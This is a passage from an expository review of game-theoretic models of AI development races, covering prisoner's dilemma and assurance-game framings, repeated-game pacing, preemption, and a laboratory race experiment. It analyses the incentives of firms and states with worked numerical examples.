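where β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random. Over time such a population can move from all safe to all unsafe and back, but it spends more of its time at the risk-dominant choice. At p = 0.6 in the previous game, chance would have to turn 68% of an unsafe population safe before imitation took over, but only 32% of a safe population unsafe.

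In the model, unsafe firms develop s times as fast as safe ones. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the profits along the way. Two unsafe firms share the prize just as two safe firms do, but they win it in 1/s of the time, so they earn s times as much per round if they avoid a setback. The firms therefore do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe only if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s.

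Safety is risk-dominant only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). An unsafe firm wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe firm wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two cases, the unsafe firm wins three times as much as the safe firm, and it also earns its share s times as fast, which gives the factor of 3s.

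With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because the firms would be better off developing safely but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. The race is a prisoner's dilemma at risks from 33% to 67%, and an assurance game from 67% to 78%, where unsafe development is risk-dominant (author's calculation). The distinction matters for policy because a firm that could verify its rival's safety would stay safe at a risk of 70%, but not at 50%.

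With five firms, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe firm that beats the rest. Both thresholds stay the same if the disaster also harms safe rivals. In a short race, a safe firm with an unsafe rival loses the prize anyway, so the disaster does it almost no further harm.

In a long race, profits along the way matter more than the prize. With a market worth 4 per round and safety costing 1, the payoffs per round match those in the laboratory game. If nobody detects unsafe work, two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 50%. But imitation favours safety once the risk is above 25%, because firms that start safe and then copy their rival do well (author's calculations from Han and colleagues' formulas). When the risk is between 25% and 50%, firms work more safely than they would if they were maximising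 their own profits. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might need to encourage risk-taking in such races.

I wouldn't put much weight on this conclusion, because it measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to customers and bystanders. It also depends on the assumption that a conditionally safe firm that has switched to unsafe work bears none of the setback risk that its unsafe rival bears. If it bore the same risk, imitation would favour it only above 50%, and firms would no longer be too safe (author's calculation). Han and colleagues find the same change when a disaster destroys both firms' payoffs.

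A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), models safe firms that can slow down unsafe rivals by slowing themselves down too, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both firms, an unsafe firm can no longer win the prize from a safe one. In a short race with a large prize, the sanctioning strategy is risk-dominant whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, so the dilemma zone disappears. Few firms have that much power over a rival, and weaker sanctions work less reliably. Sanctions can also hold back development that would have left the firms better off.

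### When one firm's precautions make another's worthwhile

Two equilibria can arise without a race. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what others do. In one of their cases, an airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in luggage transferred from an airline that screens nothing.

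The simplest version has two firms. An unprotected firm suffers a direct disaster with probability d. An unprotected rival passes a disaster on to the firm with probability t, and the firm's own protection can't prevent this. Either disaster causes a loss of L, and a disaster can destroy a firm only once.

A firm's protection is worth dL if its rival is protected. If the rival is unprotected, the firm's protection helps only when no disaster arrives from the rival, so it is worth d(1 − t)L. If protection costs less than d(1 − t)L, each firm protects itself whatever its rival does, and if it costs more than dL, neither firm does. Between these two cost thresholds, both protecting and neither protecting are equilibria.

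With L = 1,000, d = 10% and t = 20%, the thresholds are 80 and 100. If protection costs 90, the firms are in an assurance game. If it costs 150, neither firm buys it, although each would be 130 better off if both did, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma (author's calculations). Cheaper safety technology could therefore move the same industry from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

With more firms, each unprotected neighbour reduces the value of a firm's own protection. If each one can pass on a disaster independently, protection in the example is worth 100 with no unprotected neighbours, 80 with one, 64 with two, 51 with three and 41 with four. Kunreuther and Heal note that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms increases.

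This also allows one firm to tip the others. Suppose five airlines face protection costs of 45, 50, 60, 75 and 95. If none is protected, protection is worth 41 to each, so nobody buys it. With a subsidy of 5, the first airline buys it, which raises its value to the second airline to 51, so the second buys it too. Each further purchase raises the value for the next airline, to 64 for the third, 80 for the fourth and 100 for the fifth, until all five are protected. The first would then keep its protection even if the subsidy ended (author's calculation, with invented costs).

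Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003) gives conditions for such cascades when firms differ. Their *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007) shows that the smallest group of firms able to tip an industry into the better equilibrium is also the cheapest to persuade. A government might therefore not need to pay every firm.

Competition for a prize makes tipping harder. If an unprotected firm in the two-firm example also gains 50 at the expense of a protected rival by moving faster, the thresholds fall from 80 and 100 to 30 and 50. If that gain exceeds 100, neither firm would adopt protection even if it were free (author's calculation). Skipping baggage checks doesn't usually win an airline the whole market, so the airline example may be too optimistic about a technology race.

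### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

A race's payoffs determine whether it fits the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, or neither. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. People who oppose a pause in AI development often argue that each side would keep building whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

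In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of AGI development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

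A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and an assurance game if it is less than c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, so c = 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 30, the game is an assurance game, and a country should hold back only if it is more than 53% confident that its rival will too (author's calculations). So despite its title, the report doesn't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

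Both countries accelerating is always an equilibrium in this model, because c is the same whether one accelerates or both do, so following a rival adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list the constant c among the assumptions that could change the game. Suppose instead that the first country to accelerate creates a cost of 10 and the second adds another 30. Each country then wants to accelerate only if its rival doesn't (author's calculation), which makes the race a game of chicken.

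The model also allows for earnings before AGI arrives. In the example with c = 10, accelerating against a careful rival brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each period, it becomes an equilibrium for both countries to develop carefully when this earns each at least about 0.67 more per period before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would (author's calculation). Profitable safe products can therefore remove the dilemma even if the final prize stays the same.

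*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, replies to public arguments for racing. One is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called any arms control equilibrium in a tight race "extremely unstable". In the essay's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, each gets 0. If they race, the winner gains W and the other side loses W, unless the winner loses control of its system. That happens with probability q, and both sides then lose D.

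A side that builds while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. Pausing together is an equilibrium when this payoff is negative, which happens when q is above W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The table gives the payoffs for values of q below and above the threshold, with W = 1 and D = 9 (author's calculations).

| Own choice, rival's choice | q = 5% | q = 20% |
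| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build, pause | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Build, build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause, build | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5% the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is an assurance game. The essay's model matches RAND's on the main point, since both compare the gain from overtaking a careful rival with the expected damage. The size of the numbers remains in dispute. Hunter Ash, another opponent of a pause, claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In this model, that is true only if doom is less bad than winning is good.

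The essay argues that the leaders of AI companies take doom seriously enough for the assurance game to apply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Altman's and Hassabis's remarks do little to show that the game applies, because at a 1% risk doom would have to be more than 99 times as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent death from ageing might value winning very highly, in which case doom would have to be worse or more likely for the game to apply.

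Which game a player faces also depends on whose losses it counts. A government that counts harm to its whole population may face an assurance game, while a company that counts only its owners' losses faces a prisoner's dilemma in the same race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation, but only if both governments count that risk.

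Both models assume that the two sides agree about the danger. If one side puts q at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist builds whatever the other side does, and the pessimist's best response is to build too, so one optimistic side is enough to remove the safe equilibrium. The essay also assumes that nobody else builds during a pause. At q = 20%, pausing together stops being an equilibrium if a third party has more than about a 38% chance of building superintelligence first, assuming that either side could prevent this by building now (author's calculation).

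Even if pausing together is an equilibrium, the two sides may not reach it. At q = 20%, a side should pause only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. At 12%, it needs to be about 81% confident. The essay is right that its stag hunt never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing the race is, because nobody loses when both pause. But the worse losing is, the more confident a side needs to be. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the figure at q = 20% rises from 44% to 71% (author's calculations). So even in an assurance game, Aschenbrenner's worry about a rival breaking out is a reason to demand reliable verification before pausing.

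## Equilibrium when firms can watch and respond

If the two firms race only once, full safety is not an equilibrium, because each firm would cut its safety level from 1 to 0.82. If they expect to race again, a firm that cuts safety in one race may face a less careful rival in the next. That prospect can keep both firms at full safety, provided that the next race takes place and the rival notices the cut.

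### Repeated races

In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. Suppose the firms in the running example race for a series of products, each worth 1 to the winner, and both follow a rule called a grim trigger. Under this rule, each firm chooses full safety until either firm cuts safety, then chooses 0.5 in every later race.

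A firm that follows the rule expects 0.5 from every race. A firm that cuts to 0.82 expects 0.544 from one race and 0.25 from every later one. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next race. Following the rule is better if

0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.544 + 0.25δ/(1 − δ)

which means δ ≥ (0.544 − 0.5)/(0.544 − 0.25), or about 0.15. Even very impatient firms would therefore stay fully safe. With five firms, the discount factor has to be about 0.5, because a firm gains more by undercutting four careful rivals than by undercutting one (author's calculations).

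The grim trigger's threat is credible because 0.5 each is the equilibrium of a single race, so neither firm gains by departing from the punishment. Some harsher threats are not credible. If B threatened never to take precautions again after a cut by A, A could expect at most 0.074 per race after cutting, and a discount factor of only 0.09 would be enough to deter it. But B would earn 0 by carrying out the threat, so A has no reason to believe it (author's calculation). An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its threats and promises would be worth carrying out at every later point, which is true of the grim trigger but not of B's harsher threat.

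Punishment can be temporary. If the firms drop to 0.5 for one race and then return to full safety, a discount factor of 0.18 is enough. Short punishments are useful when firms can misread each other. If every race brings a 5% chance of a false alarm, a grim trigger leaves both firms at 0.5 permanently after 20 races on average, while a one-race punishment puts them at 0.5 in about one race in 20 (author's calculations).

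Slow detection is a bigger obstacle. If a firm can cut safety investment for k races before its rival notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.15. The discount factor must then be at least 0.68 for a delay of five races and 0.83 for ten (author's calculation).

Cooperation on safety can also fail when firms know which race is the last. Neither firm can punish a cut in that race, so both choose 0.5. Since nothing they do in the race before can change this, they choose 0.5 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier race. This result depends on the final race having only one equilibrium. If it had a safe and an unsafe one, the firms could deter earlier cuts by threatening to play the unsafe one.

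### Races that end

A race for a decisive prize may be the last one. Suppose each race has a probability q of settling the contest. A firm then values the next race at δ(1 − q) instead of δ. With δ = 0.95, the trigger still works as long as q is below about 84%. If q is 50%, it works only when a firm notices a cut within two races. If the first race is sure to settle the contest, the threat has no effect and the firms return to 0.5 (author's calculations).

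A disaster that prevents all later races has the opposite effect, because each firm then risks losing its future as well as the current prize. If victories never end the contest but any disaster does, firms with a discount factor of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.61 instead of 0.5, without making any threats. At discount factors of two-thirds or more, full safety is an equilibrium (author's calculations). A firm's safety choice therefore depends heavily on whether it expects the race to end in a victory or a disaster.

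### When pacing is an equilibrium

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh avoid the last-round problem by modeling a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously and choose their speeds at every moment, so each has time to respond to the other unless a disaster puts both out of business.

The safety threshold advances at speed g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the two firms have capabilities A and B, the first firm's profit is e^(αA − βB).

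They look mainly for Markov-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each firm's choice depends only on the current state (the two capabilities and the threshold) and is a best response from every possible state. A firm can't punish past conduct as such, but it can respond to the results, for instance by racing to catch up with a rival that has pulled ahead.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the more advanced firm is past the threshold. If both firms start level at the threshold, their payoffs per unit of current profit are

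both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race forever: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

where r is the discount rate. Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the hazard, so pacing together is better if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, pacing forever can't be an equilibrium. No rival can overtake a firm that starts level and races at full speed, so either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by itself.

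The other cutoff applies to a firm leading a rival that always races. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. It gets nothing in return from the rival, so β doesn't affect its choice. The leader prefers to race if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

The two cutoffs give three cases. When the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

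| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms each expect 0.4 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. Both patterns are equilibria, although both firms prefer pacing.

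Suppose one firm starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while its rival always races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both then race. The leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and expects 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader would expect 0.370 from the same slowdown (author's calculation). Slowing down is therefore the right choice in only one of the two equilibria, and the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level.

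The pacing equilibrium doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold gives up its lead only if the lead is less than about 0.29, the point at which it earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a larger lead, it races forever. Two level firms that are already more than about 0.06 past the threshold also race forever, because the hazard would continue while they paused to let safety catch up (author's calculations). An agreement to pace could therefore come too late even if both firms would have kept it a little earlier.

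Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so of the two patterns, only pacing is still an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9 (author's calculation). Safety research has an unusually strong effect here because it shortens the wait that pacing requires. But fast progress doesn't always remove the bad equilibrium. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, and does so slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

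### What memory adds

Fudenberg and Koh also let strategies depend on the whole history, which makes trigger strategies possible. Under these strategies, both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat is credible and sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing together pays each firm at least as much as racing together. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. History-dependent strategies therefore don't make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard, although the trigger argument applies to many other kinds of profit.

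Even complicated threats may fail to prevent racing when the hazard is low. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, both firms race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with them level at the threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1, this result requires the discount rate and the effective hazard to add up to more than 5 (author's calculation), so it doesn't cover the example with a discount rate of 3.

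Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. When profits grow faster than the discount rate and the hazard rate combined (r + λ < α), Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. The firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own comes later. The model leaves out losses to customers and bystanders, who would be better off if the firms paced instead.

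### How late a firm can find out

The trigger works so well because a rival notices any change of speed at once. But AI companies can often develop a system internally for some time before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

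A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap. With a constant hazard, the cheating firm expects

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

per unit of initial profit, where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing survives if this is no more than the pacing payoff of 0.4. The table gives the longest lag at which it does, with the other numbers as before (author's calculations).

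| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is 1 or higher, a firm gains nothing by going past the threshold even if its rival never responds, so pacing doesn't depend on the threat of a response. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, pacing does depend on that threat, and the safer the technology seems, the faster a firm has to find out what its rival is doing. Both firms racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

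The example does not fix the length of a unit of time. If racing raised a firm's own profit at a rate of 100% a year against a rival that stood still, a unit would last two years, and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be about 15 months. But the firm would then have to discount the future at 150% a year (author's calculation), far more than any normal business does. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many months of secrecy a real industry could tolerate.

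Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. An evaluator who reported only whether a system was safe would help less with pacing than one who also reported how capable it was.

### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, so it cannot threaten to resume racing. Stopping is also more convincing, because a rival that sees the firm stop knows it will not come back.

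If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. With the profit formula above and a hazard that rises with the technology, a firm whose rival has stopped will also stop once the hazard reaches α, because further growth is then no longer worth the risk. Either firm can therefore stop at that point knowing that the other will follow, so neither goes further.

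This is still later than both firms would like. If they could agree on a common date, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β, because each firm's progress also takes profit from the other. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard that starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4, competing firms stop at 4.0 units of time, with a 63% chance of disaster by then. The agreed date would be 2.3, with a 31% chance (author's calculation, with an invented hazard).

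Delayed news and doubt about the rival make matters worse. In one example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time and the discount rate is 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, and racing forever only 1.18 times. Each firm may be facing a rival that will never stop, and news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4% in any equilibrium (author's calculations from their formulas). Such low trust can support stopping only because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing.

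Firms don't always do better when they learn of a rival's actions sooner. If there is an 8.3% chance that the rival is rational, stopping together is an equilibrium when news takes 2.5 units of time to arrive. When it takes 1 unit, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When it takes half a unit, two rational firms stop at least some of the time in every equilibrium (author's calculations). With quicker news, a firm loses less by carrying on until it sees the rival stop, but if both firms wait, neither stops. A firm gains by stopping first and counting on the rival to follow only when news travels faster still.

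### When a firm expects its rival to deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws a much bleaker conclusion. Two players have a technology worth V and decide when to deploy it. With probability π it works safely, and otherwise both suffer a disaster of size D. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

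follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, doesn't affect this choice because it is the same whether or not the player leads.

Suppose that π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and the follower gets nothing. A player then prefers to lead when V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 37.5. At V = 20, the expected loss is 14 from leading and 20 from following, so the player deploys. The paper calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. Raising D to 1,000 moves its upper end to 262.5 and leaves its lower end unchanged. With D at 100, giving the follower 40% of the prize would eliminate the region (author's calculations).

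The comparison leaves out a third possibility, that neither player deploys for now. In the example, both would then get 0, which is better than −14 or −20. Suppose a player expects its rival to deploy with probability x if it waits. Its expected payoff from waiting is −20x, compared with −14 from deploying, so deploying is better only if x is above 70%. If D is 1,000, x has to be above 97% (author's calculation). The size of the disaster therefore matters again when the rival might not deploy.

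The paper assumes that a player treats its rival's acceleration as the default. It defends this on the grounds that it studies a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues let both players choose whether to accelerate. The assumption could fit the last days before a deployment that nobody can stop. It is harder to defend when companies can still see and respond to each other's choices, because the model then also needs to explain whether the rival will go ahead.

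The size of the disaster also matters again when players believe that one of them is more careful than the other. A player that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% has a reason to deploy first to keep the rival from doing so. With D = 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If the percentages were reversed, it would wait until V reached 28.6 (author's calculations). So if each player thought it was the safer one, both would hurry, and a larger disaster would make them hurry more.

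### Leaders, laggards and early deployment

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies a race between two states that ends when one of them wins or causes a disaster. Each state gradually learns about a technology. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

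Suppose the states are level and both plan to wait until one has mastered the technology. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. If one deploys the weaker version now, it has a chance x of ending the race at once, which spares it that expected loss, and a chance d of causing a disaster. Waiting is an equilibrium only if

d ≥ ex/2

assuming that the more capable version is too risky to tempt either of them. With an enmity of 0.5 and an even chance of ending the race, deploying early has to carry a disaster risk of at least 12.5% to put the states off (author's calculation). Smaller risks are worth taking for each of them and bad for both.

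Threats of later punishment would add little here. If early deployment succeeds, the race is over, so a rival could punish only an attempt that had failed. Stafford and colleagues consider only Markov-perfect equilibria, which exclude such punishments anyway.

They find that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's basic technology works reasonably well, the laggard deploys before it understands the risks, and the leader may deploy earlier to beat it. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

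Safety improvements can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most capable version if that version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both always deploy it if the chance is below about 17%. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. This holds even in the safest equilibrium of the race.

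### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what firms have to lose while both hold back and in what a rival can still do once a firm has gone ahead.

| Model | Payoff while both hold back | Rival's response once a firm goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Profits that continue to grow | It can race too, after a lag |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profits that stay constant | None if it has already stopped |
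| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Left out | None |
| Stafford and colleagues | A chance of a safe victory later | Only if the early attempt fails |

Restraint is easiest to sustain when firms earn money in the meantime and any advantage from cheating builds up slowly. Today's AI companies have large revenues and release new systems every few months, so their situation resembles the first row more than the third. That would change if one firm expected its next system to settle the contest. The prospect of losing profits in a later race would no longer deter it, and rivals who anticipated this would have a reason to move first.

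The models also differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm, so the leader can lower it by slowing down. A firm level with a racing rival can't, because the rival will advance the frontier anyway. The cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats every player as if it were level with a racing rival.

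### What makes a conditional pledge credible

Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, he answered, "I think so." A pledge to pause on those terms combines a promise to hold back while others do with a threat to resume if they don't, and both must be worth carrying out.

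In the pacing example, the promise to pace and the threat to race are both credible at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing together is worth more than racing together, and a leader whose rival always races does better by racing too. At a hazard of 0.4, the promise is not credible, because each firm would expect 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing (author's calculation). A firm that believes the danger is small therefore can't credibly promise to pace, even if its managers sincerely want to keep the promise. If the hazard is above 1, a leader would not carry out the threat to race, but pacing is an equilibrium without it.

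The wording of the condition also matters. If each firm promises to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date to stop, though each would still have to trust the other not to wait and check. Or one firm could stop first, which makes sense only if it expects its rival to notice quickly and follow.

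A firm must also remain able to carry out its threat. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask how a leading state could persuade a laggard to stay out of a race. Regular payments fail because the leader has no reason to continue them once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

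Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its technology instead. This keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. They compare the arrangement to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the rewards for winning are high, the gap between the two sides must be neither too small nor too large. Sharing also gives the laggard more technology to misuse, a concern that critics have raised about civilian nuclear assistance.

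If a pledge depends on every competitor, any one of them can veto it, even a firm too far behind to affect the danger. A pledge could instead follow the pacing equilibrium, where the laggard keeps racing, and require restraint from firms well behind the frontier only once they catch up.

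## How people and companies behave in races

The equilibria described so far assume that players know their payoffs and choose the best move available, but real people may do neither. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play their race in a laboratory, so the players' choices can be compared with an equilibrium calculated from the same payoffs.

### People in a laboratory race

Participants, recruited online, each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on play. Each acted as a company racing against one other participant for a prize worth £2. After every round, both players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished.

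Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions publicly. They expected people who faced a maximum private risk of 90% to choose the safe option more often than people who faced 60%. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on each person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. They then added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%.

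The table compares the equilibrium of their four-strategy game with the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

| Maximum private risk | Unsafe moves in equilibrium | Unsafe moves by people | Participants | Share from South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 64.0% | 97 | 69% |
| 60% | 100% | 55.8% | 105 | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 56.4% | 136 | 43% |

(One figure caption in the paper has the 10% group choosing unsafe least often, but the paper's own summary statistics give the order shown here.)

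In equilibrium, all moves are unsafe at 60% and none are at 90%. Among people, the share of unsafe moves barely differed between the two groups. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the data are compatible with a share about 5 percentage points lower in the 90% group than in the 60% group, or 7 points higher (author's calculation). But a fall from 100% to 0% would almost certainly have been visible even in a sample of this size.

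The 10% group was about 8 points more unsafe than the other two, which is the direction the theory suggests. But participants weren't randomly assigned to a risk level, which weakens the comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the 60% races in the summer of 2024, the 90% races from August to October, and the 10% races between November 2024 and July 2025, and the groups differed a good deal in nationality. In regressions that account for participants' backgrounds, the differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant.

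People were more careful than they would be in equilibrium at low and medium risk, and much less careful at high risk. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model resembled this pattern only when imitation was very noisy. In their best fit, β, which sets how strongly payoffs guide imitation, is 0.01. At that value, a player who compares payoffs with someone earning 50 more, which is half the prize, copies that person 62% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs had no effect (author's calculation). Because payoffs matter so little in this model, we can't learn much from it about whether people were heading for an equilibrium.

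### How people responded to their rivals

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had. In one of their regressions, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4. A player with a 50% chance of being unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one (author's calculation).

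In the theory's terms, the players' safety choices were complements, but fairly weak ones. If the association is causal, one extra unsafe move by a player raises the rival's chance of an unsafe move by about 20 percentage points in the next round, the first player's by about 4 points in the round after that, and the rival's by less than 1 point in the following round (author's calculation). A response of this strength spreads unsafe conduct between two players but does not make both unsafe all the time.

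Copying a rival can raise a player's expected payoff, so it doesn't have to come from fear or anger. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is unsafe at random in 56% of rounds, a player who is always safe expects a payoff of about 7, and one who is always unsafe expects about 12. A player who opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's last move expects about 38 (author's calculation). The copier never finishes behind and takes only the risk needed to stay level or half a step ahead.

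*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from a second pattern, for which the evidence is much weaker. In the fullest regression, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe move change when a player's lead grows by one step (calculated here from the published coefficients).

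| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
| --- | --- |
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were clearly more inclined to take risks than players who were ahead only when both sides had just been safe. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again than players who were behind. This could be because players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to be unsafe from the start. If so, falling behind might increase risk-taking more than these figures show, but the experiment can't separate the effect of position from players' existing inclinations because it didn't assign leads at random.

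### What an exploratory result can support

Researchers register a prediction before seeing the data, so it can fail. They pick out exploratory patterns afterward, and with enough comparisons, some of these will look convincing by luck. Researchers usually correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they have made more comparisons.

The link with the rival's last move passes that test easily, since its estimate in the simpler regression is seven times its standard error. The link with falling behind does not pass, because its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) is 0.048 in one version and 0.113 in another. Adjusting for just two comparisons would raise even the lower figure well above the conventional limit of 0.05.

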